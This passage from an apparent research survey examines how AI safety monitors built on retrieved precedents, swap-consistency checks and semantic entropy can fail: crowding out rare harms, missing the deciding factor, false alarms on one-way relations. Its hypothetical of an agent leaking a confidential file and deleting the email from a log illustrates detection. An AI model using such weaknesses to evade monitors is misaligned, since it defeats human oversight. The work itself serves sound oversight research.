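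But the threshold is still a bias attached to a single item, as in Holman's model. It applies equally in every direction from the case, so it cannot extend a decision to worse conduct without also extending it to milder conduct. Lu and colleagues' experiments vary the number of votes and the makeup of the library but not the thresholds, so they don't show how much this design contributes to CaseLaw's accuracy.

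### Common cases crowd out rare ones

Embedding searches tend to return central items too often and outlying ones too rarely. The way designers build case banks can make this worse. *AgentAuditor* and *Workerville* both keep the most typical run from each cluster, so an unusual run at the edge of a cluster never enters the bank. Yang and colleagues' filter leaves out any image that the model still misjudges after revising its caption, and these are likely to be the hardest cases.

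Monitors that look up typical cases do well on average. When Luo and colleagues turned off the clustering step in *AgentAuditor*, F1 fell from 96.3 to 78.7. However, rare kinds of harm make up few of the cases in a test set, so an average over that set is weak evidence of how well a monitor catches them.

Voting can make the problem worse. Suppose a new post has a similarity of 0.83 to each of three stored cases of an unusual kind, and 0.80 to each of 13 copies of a common kind. If all 16 clear their thresholds, the common label wins by 13 votes to 3. CaseLaw uses similarity only to break ties, so the closer match to the unusual cases doesn't change the result.

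Lu and colleagues tested both conditions that lead to this. When they raised the share of near-duplicates from zero to 75 percent in a library kept at 40,000 cases, the average F1 across the four labels fell from 83.8 to 69.5. In another test, when they gave the most common label eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall for the label that CaseLaw recognized worst fell from 76.6 to 51.4 percent. These are measured effects of crowding, but it is an inference that the same thing happens to rare kinds of case within a label.

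Giving each case its own threshold may offer some protection. If a broad case keeps voting against safe posts, calibration should raise its threshold. Unlike CSLS, this method penalizes a case only for wrong votes. It doesn't help a rare case that never ranks in the top 16.

In one version of Mazzoni and Failla's benchmark, the model could choose only among the rules that appeared in the five retrieved precedents, or say that the comment broke none, so it could not name the right rule if the search had missed it. On the Reddit test set, this restriction reduced the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule from 43.9 to 28.7 percent and raised the share of harmless comments that it cleared from 63.2 to 87.6 percent. The restriction did not increase misses in the six large communities, where the search had many more past decisions to draw on. A monitor that can find only the kinds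 of violations it has just looked up will probably be weakest where precedents are scarce.

What a system does when no case in the bank is close also matters. CaseLaw sends the post to a person, while *AgentAuditor* and *Workerville* supply three cases however distant they are. Yang and colleagues found some support for leaving distant cases out. LLaVA's F1 rose by 11.2 points when it always received the precedent with the closest caption, and by 17.0 when it received that precedent only if the caption similarity was at least 0.8. Both gains are much larger than LLaVA's gain in their main test, so comparing them is more informative than the size of either.

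### Close matches without the deciding factor

Two cases can be alike in nearly everything except the point that determined the decision. *Enhancing Legal Case Retrieval via Scaling High-quality Synthetic Query-Candidate Pairs* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Chinese criminal law. A lawyer searches for cases involving minor and moderate injuries to the head and chest. One past case involves a stabbing that caused severe injuries to the head and chest, and another involves a punch that broke an arm, a moderate injury. The stabbing case matches the location of the injuries, but the punch case is the better precedent because the court's decision depends on how severe the injuries are.

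Specialized training can reduce such errors. Gao and colleagues trained an encoder on about 100,000 short queries, partly by pairing each query with a case that had the same main charge and a similar sentence. On a test of 107 queries, an average of 56.3 percent of its top five results were relevant, compared with 46.5 percent for BGE-M3, a general encoder. Some of the improvement may come from the style of the queries, since a language model had shortened them in both the training data and the test.

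Training an encoder cannot solve the whole problem, because which way a decision carries over depends on which side each factor favors. Take the open leak that reviewers flagged, with its confidential file (a), outside recipient (b) and user's request (x), and compare it with two new emails:

- The hidden leak has a, b and x, and the agent also deleted the email from the log (c).
- The excused email has a, b and x, and the recipient had also signed a confidentiality agreement (y).

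Each new email shares all three of the open leak's factors and has one of its own. A program that counts factors therefore gives both emails the same cosine similarity to the open leak, 3/√(3 × 4), or about 0.87, so no similarity threshold can separate them. But the earlier decision settles only the hidden leak, because the agreement might outweigh the reasons for flagging the excused email.

A monitor can also make the opposite error. If reviewers have flagged only the hidden leak, a search for cases similar to a new open leak will return the hidden one with the same score of 0.87, and a monitor that copies its label will flag the open leak. This is a false alarm if reviewers flagged the hidden leak because of the deletion.

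A language model that reads both cases could notice the missing factor, especially if the precedent comes with an explanation. The evidence on explanations is mixed. When Luo and colleagues removed the written reasoning from *AgentAuditor*, F1 fell from 96.3 to 83.7, which eliminated nearly all the benefit of the precedents. When Yang and colleagues removed the reasons from their image precedents, the gain from retrieval shrank by only 1.6 points. CaseLaw stores reasons for auditors but doesn't use them in the vote, so it has no later step that could catch the missing factor.

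### Precedents as a way to align AI

Some researchers want to use past cases to shape how an AI model behaves, as well as to monitor it. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) sets out the legal argument, comparing AI models to judges, who have to apply general language to situations that nobody foresaw. Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, trains a model with a written list of principles. Caputo objects that a principle such as "good for humanity" leaves the model to fill in the meaning from its training data, so developers cannot easily predict what it will do in a new situation. Decided cases give the principle more definite content. They may also be easier to agree on, since people who disagree about what fairness is can often agree that a particular decision was fair.

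The idea goes back to two 2023 projects by researchers at the University of Washington. *Case Law Grounding*, by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, proposed using precedents to align the decisions of people and AI. *Case Repositories* proposed a way to build a collection of them. As Caputo describes it, the researchers took questions from an online legal advice forum and asked legal experts which of several AI responses they preferred and what would change their minds. The experts named factors such as the user's location or whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then wrote new versions of each question that varied those factors, and members of the public judged how an AI should respond to them.

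Caputo sees a gap in this plan. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he notes that any two cases are similar and different in countless ways, so a collection of cases does not determine which similarities should count. The experts' factors help, but they reflect the views of a few people, and a model may still generalize from the cases in some other way. He recommends more formal work on which similarities and differences matter, and would supplement written principles with decided cases.

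Varying one factor at a time also shows in which direction a decision carries over. Suppose people decide that an AI should refuse a certain request from a 16-year-old because of the user's age. That decision carries over to a 13-year-old but not to a 19-year-old, although both are three years away. If the collection contains the same request from users of several ages, it shows where the answer changes and on which side of that point the AI should refuse, neither of which can be worked out from the distance between two embeddings.

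It is still unclear whether such a collection makes a model more predictable. When Caputo described the method, its designers had not yet used it to train a language model, and he has since begun working with them. The best evidence for combining rules with cases comes from moderation, where precedents helped Jev even when it already had every written rule. Laya's results suggest that not every model can use precedents.

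### Finding the old decisions that a new ruling should reopen

When reviewers add a new ruling to the bank, the monitor can immediately retrieve it for later cases. Cases it has already decided do not benefit, because their searches ran before the ruling existed. To find the old cases that the ruling might change, an overseer has to check which of them would now lead the monitor to retrieve it. This requires a reverse search, which is different from an ordinary search that starts from the new ruling.

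Suppose the monitor uses the three nearest precedents. A new ruling R arrives, and there are three old decisions:

| Old decision | Similarity to R | Similarity to its third-best precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.70 |

A search from R for the two nearest decisions returns A and B. But R would not have been among the three precedents for either, since each already had three that were closer. It would have been among the precedents for C, which the search leaves out. The correct rule is to reopen an old decision x if

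s(x, R) > τ(x)

where s(x, R) is its similarity to the new ruling and τ(x) is its similarity to its third-best precedent.

This takes little compute if the system saves τ(x) with every decision. For 40,000 old decisions, a program computes 40,000 similarities and compares each with the saved τ(x). Only the decisions that pass need a new verdict. If τ(x) is missing, the program has to repeat all 40,000 searches.

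Changing the label of an existing precedent is an easier problem. If the system records which precedents each decision used, an overseer can look up every decision that relied on the relabeled precedent without a search.

Even a perfect reverse search finds only the decisions for which the monitor would have retrieved the new ruling. It may miss decisions that the ruling contradicts if their wording is too different. If the bank lists the factors in each case, reviewers can also apply the a fortiori reasoning that courts use to find old decisions whose outcomes would have to be different under the new ruling.

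Lu and colleagues face a version of this problem whenever the platform changes a policy. They take a batch of example posts that the new rule affects, search the library for similar cases, and add a keyword search for the people or groups involved. Moderators then read the results and correct the labels. This is still a forward search, though using many varied examples should widen its reach. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the affected cases it finds.

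Correcting a case library after a policy change can be a large task. In the benchmark, a policy change altered the labels of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts. If the same share applied to a library of 40,000 cases, moderators would have to correct about 8,000. With 16 results per search, they would need at least 500 example posts to find them all, even if no two searches returned the same case. Posts covered by some of the new exemptions would also be hard to find by topic. For example, one exemption covers factual posts about a specific person that do not generalize to all men or all women, and such posts can be about almost anything.

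The benchmark gives some idea of how much uncorrected precedents reduce recall. After the policy change, CaseLaw's average recall fell only from 83.9 to 82.8 percent with the revised labels in its library. Qwen3.5's fell from 64.9 to 53.8 percent with precedents that kept their old labels, and from 49.8 to 46.1 percent without any precedents. The new policy therefore accounts for part of the larger drop, and the outdated labels probably account for much of the rest.

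## Consistency checks that swap the two items

Precedents help a monitor only where people have already decided similar cases. When no one can tell whether an AI system's answer is right, an overseer can still check whether its answers contradict each other. One of the easiest ways to find contradictions is to ask a question again with its two items swapped, provided the overseer knows how the swap should change the answer, if at all.

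### Checking answers that no one can verify

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general method. A tester looks for rules of the form

P(x₁, x₂, ...) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, ...)

P is a relation that people can confirm between the inputs, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers, even if nobody knows them. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If the model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

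Fluri and colleagues ran their main test on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling cannot change who is winning, so they compared the program's evaluations of 200,000 such positions in different orientations, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6 percent of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09 percent. These mistakes are rare, but a novice can recognize them. When the researchers searched for failures with an algorithm instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to nine times as many large ones.

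Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks on forecasts and gave them a common unit. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 50 percent and its opposite 60 percent, while another gives 89 percent and 1 percent. Both totals are 10 points off, but the second error is worse, because a probability of 1 percent should have been 11 percent. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If p is the probability given to the event and q the probability given to its opposite, this is

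V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The first pair of forecasts gives about 0.01 and the second about 0.06.

Paleka and colleagues found that better consistency went with more accurate forecasts for every forecaster they tested. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, but other checks gave little information about accuracy. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular checks. It did better on those checks but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency is therefore more useful as a sign of accuracy than as something to optimize for. A model can also pass without being informative, since giving 50 percent to every event and to its opposite satisfies the rule that the two must add up to 100 percent.

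### Commutativity scores

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, turned the swap test into a score for judges that compare two items. For n items, the commutativity score is

s = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ 1[F(xᵢ, xⱼ) = F(xⱼ, xᵢ)]

F(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the item that the judge prefers when xᵢ comes first. The bracket equals 1 if the judge prefers the same item in both orders and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over each pair once. Four items make six pairs, so a judge that is consistent on five pairs scores 5/6, or 0.83. A judge that picks at random scores about 0.5, while one that always picks whichever item comes first scores 0.

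DeepSeek-V2, one of the more consistent models tested, scored 72.8 percent when judging which summary was more coherent, 86.7 percent when judging which document was more relevant to a query, and 91.9 percent when judging which event came first. The relevance task swapped the two documents being compared for the same query but never swapped the query with a document, so even a perfect score would not show that relevance is symmetric.

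Liu and colleagues also reworded the judging prompt ten times for each task. For nearly all the models and tasks, the wordings that made a judge more commutative also made it agree more with people. An overseer can therefore use commutativity to compare prompts without human labels. Part of the link is arithmetic. If swapping the order changes a judge's choice on a share u of the pairs, the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders for each of them, so its average accuracy cannot exceed 1 − u/2. At 72.8 percent commutativity, that limit is 86.4 percent. DeepSeek-V2's actual agreement with people on summaries was 72.7 percent. If both orders count equally, about half of its disagreements with people were the same in both orders, so no swap test would have found them.

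Training can raise a model's commutativity score. Liu and colleagues worked out a ranking from contradictory human preferences and trained Llama 3 8B on comparisons that followed it. The model's commutativity rose from 70.2 to 91.2 percent, and its agreement with people rose from 64.3 to 70.1 percent. Training on the uncorrected preferences raised them to 88.4 and 70.3 percent, so the correction made the judge more consistent but did not make it agree more with people.

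An average can also hide where a judge is inconsistent. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Four judge models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of sets of three summaries formed a cycle, yet a third to a half of the documents had at least one. On fluency, one judge had cycles in two thirds of the documents.

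Those shares are less alarming than they sound, because eight summaries make 56 sets of three, and a single cycle is enough to count a document. For the judge with the lowest average, cycles scattered at random would affect about 36 percent of the documents, and the actual figure was 33 percent. There is better evidence that cycles concentrate in particular documents for Mistral Small, the judge with the highest average. In its worst document, 30.4 percent of the sets formed cycles. Those 17 cycles were about a quarter of the roughly 69 found across all 30 documents. Gupta and Kumar didn't test swaps, but swap failures could cluster in the same way. An overseer should therefore report swap failures for each case or type of case as well as on average.

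### What a swap should do

Before counting a changed answer as a failure, a tester has to know how the relation behaves.

| Relation | Example question | Effect of exchanging the items |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, same meaning, same entity | Do these two records describe the same incident? | The answer stays the same |
| Better than, worse than, older than | Is this leak worse than that one? | "Yes" becomes "no" |
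| Entailment, binding precedent, strength of evidence | Does the decision in this case settle that one? | The first answer doesn't determine the second |

For "better than", the expected effect of a swap depends on how the question is worded. If a judge prefers A to B, its answer to "is A better than B?" should change from yes to no when the two are exchanged, but its answer to "which is better?" should still be A. If the two are tied, the answer to the first question should be no in both orders.

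If one sentence contradicts another, the reverse must also be true, but models sometimes label a pair a contradiction in only one order. De Paiva and colleagues cite earlier work in which human annotators did this more often than their models.

It is also easy to put a relation in the wrong row. In their 2018 swap experiments, Wang and colleagues assumed that neutral pairs, which have neither entailment nor contradiction, usually stay neutral when swapped. But "I bought books" is neutral towards "I bought 5 books", and swapping the two produces an entailment. One model's accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 80.0 to 66.4 percent after the swap, and some of those apparent errors may have been correct answers.

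### False alarms on one-way relations

Suppose a monitor judges whether the decision in one case settles another case, and a tester asks about 1,000 pairs in both directions. The decision settles the other case in only one direction for 200 pairs, in both directions for 20, and in neither for 780. A perfect monitor gives different answers in the two directions for 200 pairs, so a symmetry check reports a 20 percent failure rate, and every failure is a false alarm. A worse monitor, which answers yes in both directions whenever yes is correct in at least one, gives 200 wrong answers and passes the check with no failures.

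Training a model to pass would teach it the same mistake. Suppose a developer applies to entailment the penalty that Li, Gupta and colleagues used to make contradiction more symmetric. Let a be the probability the model gives to a true entailment, and b the probability it gives to the false reverse. With equal weight on the labels and the penalty, training tries to minimize

loss = −log a − log(1 − b) + |log a − log b|

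The first two terms are the usual penalties for wrong answers, and both are zero when a is 1 and b is 0. But when a is larger than b, the last term equals log a − log b, and log a cancels in the sum. This leaves −log(1 − b) − log b, which is lowest when b is 0.5, so the model does best by giving a probability of 0.5 to an entailment labeled false. If the last term is multiplied by a quarter, the best value of b is still 0.2 instead of zero.

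The 2018 experiments may include a real example. The ADV model, which labeled most swapped entailments as entailments, was the only one trained with a penalty for breaking logical rules. Wang and colleagues did not establish that the penalty caused these labels.

Better checks exist for all three one-way relations. If A entails B, then B may or may not entail A, but it cannot contradict A. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses this weaker test, which requires only that a contradiction remain a contradiction after a swap and that no other pair become one.

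For evidence, the correct check is Bayes' rule:

P(A|B) × P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A)

In the earlier example of leaks and opened files, the conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.18 fail a symmetry check but satisfy Bayes' rule, because multiplying them by the base rates of 0.1 and 0.5 respectively gives 0.09 both times. A model that answers 0.5 to both questions passes the symmetry check but violates Bayes' rule, because its products are 0.05 and 0.25. When Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 against Bayes' rule in 2023, the two products differed by more than 0.04 in 58.8 percent of 51 sets of questions.

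For binding precedents, a tester can change one factor whose effect is known and check that the decision doesn't move the wrong way. Fluri and colleagues did this with bail decisions by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, or 5 percent, the model denied bail with the original criminal record but approved it with a worse one. Similarly, a monitor that flags the open leak should still flag it after a tester adds that the agent deleted the email from the log.

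### Semantic entropy and two-way entailment

An overseer sometimes needs a symmetric relation but has only a directed one. Semantic entropy, a method for spotting answers a model may have made up, solves this by requiring entailment in both directions.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and calculates

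SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of group c. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Putting the first two together gives 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is.

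Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, present semantic entropy as a partial solution to overseeing models when people cannot easily check the answers. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a 79 percent chance of getting a higher uncertainty score than a right one, compared with 69 percent for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The method does not detect errors that a model repeats every time.

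Requiring entailment in both directions makes the relation symmetric, because swapping A and B doesn't change the condition "A entails B and B entails A". But it also discards the information that one item entails the other when the reverse is false. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly reported that the model was making things up.

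*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that grouping methods also assume the relation is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. True sameness of meaning is transitive, and Kuhn and colleagues rely on this to save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) describes a version that uses the group's first member. But the program that judges entailment makes mistakes, so its verdicts may not be transitive.

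Suppose three answers say that an agent "sent" the payroll file (A), "shared" it (B), and "gave access to" it (C), and the program matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins it, but C starts its own group because it does not match A. If B comes first, both of the others join it. With each answer counted equally, the entropy is 0.64 in the first case and zero in the second. A monitor might therefore flag or pass the same three answers depending on which one it processed first.

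*VISTA* (2026) avoids this by testing every pair in both directions and then joining all answers that a chain of matches connects. The groups no longer depend on order, but A and C always end up together even though the program rejected that match, so one wrong match can merge two large groups. *HEDGE* (2025) also joins answers this way and adds a filter to keep contradictory answers apart. Testing every pair takes more computation, since ten answers require 90 entailment judgments.

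In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared two-way entailment with human grouping. GPT-4o mini gave 100 answers to each of 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent". One person sorted the answers by meaning, and the researchers checked how often each method agreed with that person about whether two answers belonged together.

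| Grouping method | Several meanings among the answers | One meaning among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, judged by GPT-4o mini | 84% | 80% |
| Two-way entailment, judged by a small specialized model | 85% | 89% |
| Embeddings, tightest distance setting | 82% | 77% |
| Embeddings, loosest distance setting | 66% | 76% |

Two-way entailment did best on this measure. When the answers had several meanings, though, it beat well-chosen embedding settings by only a few points, and one embedding setting scored slightly higher on another measure of agreement. The comparison also rests on one person's labels. Kuhn and colleagues had reported higher accuracy, 92.7 and 95.5 percent, for their entailment program on two sets of questions.

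Recent results are mixed too. When *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact word matching with two-way entailment on two sets of trivia questions, every method based on agreement became slightly worse at detecting errors. Of 200 pairs of answers that the entailment program merged, 8 percent were clearly wrong merges. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy and 15 other detectors on 17 datasets and found that their performance depends on the task and the model.

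### Combining two scores

A monitor can turn two directed scores into a single decision by requiring both to reach a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, and the monitor scores how well a new run matches an old leak at 0.82 and how well the leak matches the run at 0.55. It rejects the match because the second score is below 0.70.

| Rule | Value compared with 0.70 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Either direction is enough | 0.82 | Accept |
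| Both directions must pass | 0.55 | Reject |
| The mean must pass | 0.685 | Reject |

Accepting a pair when either direction passes misses fewer real matches than requiring both to pass, but it lets in more false ones. Suppose each direction passes for 80 percent of real matches and 5 percent of false ones, and errors in the two directions are independent. The "either" rule then accepts 96 percent of real matches and 9.75 percent of false ones, while the "both" rule accepts 64 percent and 0.25 percent. The actual difference between the rules should be smaller, because one model usually produces both scores and will often make the same mistake twice.

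Which of these errors is dangerous depends on what a match leads to. If a match with a known leak makes the monitor flag a run, "either" gives more false alarms and "both" misses more leaks. If a match with an approved case lets the run through, "either" lets more harmful runs pass. A monitor that uses both kinds of precedent might reasonably accept a match with a leak on either score, but a match with an approved case only on both.

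The mean usually falls between the two rules, because a high score can make up for a low one. Averaging also reduces bias from presentation order. When Liu and colleagues averaged a judge's probabilities over both orders before ranking summaries, the ranking's correlation with human rankings rose from 0.277 to 0.312 for Mistral 7B, but only from 0.377 to 0.389 for the more commutative Llama 3 8B.

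A softer way of combining the two directions can also help with answers like the two BSkyB dates. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which grades how closely answers are related instead of sorting them into groups. In the version that McCabe and colleagues used, each direction adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The two dates score 1.5 out of 2, whereas strict grouping treats them as different. McCabe and colleagues also ranked 11 ways to detect wrong answers. Kernel language entropy and a method that averages the two entailment probabilities both came in the top three, while the original semantic entropy came seventh or lower. Both methods also differ from semantic entropy in other ways, so the ranking doesn't show that softer combination was the reason they did better.

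For "better than", swapping the items should reverse the answer, so the program has to reverse one of the two answers before combining them. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find the database record that describes the same thing as a given record. The model compares two candidates in both orders. A candidate gets two points if the model picks it both times. If the model picks a different candidate each time, each gets one point, so an order effect counts as a tie.

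None of these rules is right for a question that has a direction. If the question is whether the old decision settles the new case, the monitor should use the score for that question alone. The reverse score measures something else, and averaging it in can turn a correct acceptance into a rejection.

Whatever the rule, the monitor should log both scores and the gap between them, which is 0.27 here. A mean of 0.685 could come from two scores of 0.685, which would suggest a borderline match, or from 0.82 and 0.55, which suggest that the direction or the order of the items matters. The log also lets reviewers apply a different rule later without rerunning the model, and check whether large gaps are more common in particular kinds of case.

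### Comparing a swap with a repeat

A gap of 0.27 means little if scores for the same prompt vary by as much. Suppose repeated scores for an identical prompt have a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between two single scores has a standard error of 0.10 × √2, or 0.14, so a gap of 0.27 is just under two standard errors and could be chance. If the tester asks each question ten times and the averages still differ by 0.27, the standard error falls to 0.045 and the gap is about six times the standard error. Chance is then a poor explanation, but the tester still needs the crossed design to distinguish an effect of role from an effect of position.

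With yes-or-no answers, the tester can ask about each pair three times, twice with the same prompt and once with the items exchanged. Suppose that among 500 pairs, 60 answers (12 percent) change on the repeat and 100 (20 percent) change on the swap. The swap then adds 8 percentage points to the background rate, and attributing the full 20 percent to the swap would more than double its apparent effect.

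A control for randomness has to use as many prompts as the test. Fluri and colleagues tested whether rewording a question changed a forecast. They measured the largest difference among the forecasts for four versions of the question, and the largest difference tends to grow with the number of versions. They therefore asked the identical question four times as a control. Randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the large differences they had found.

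Testing many pairs also produces false positives. If a monitor compares 1,000 pairs and reports every gap larger than two standard errors, it will report about 46 even if swapping has no effect. A limit of three standard errors would reduce that to about three. An overseer can also rerun only the reported pairs with new samples, since gaps that arose by chance will mostly shrink.
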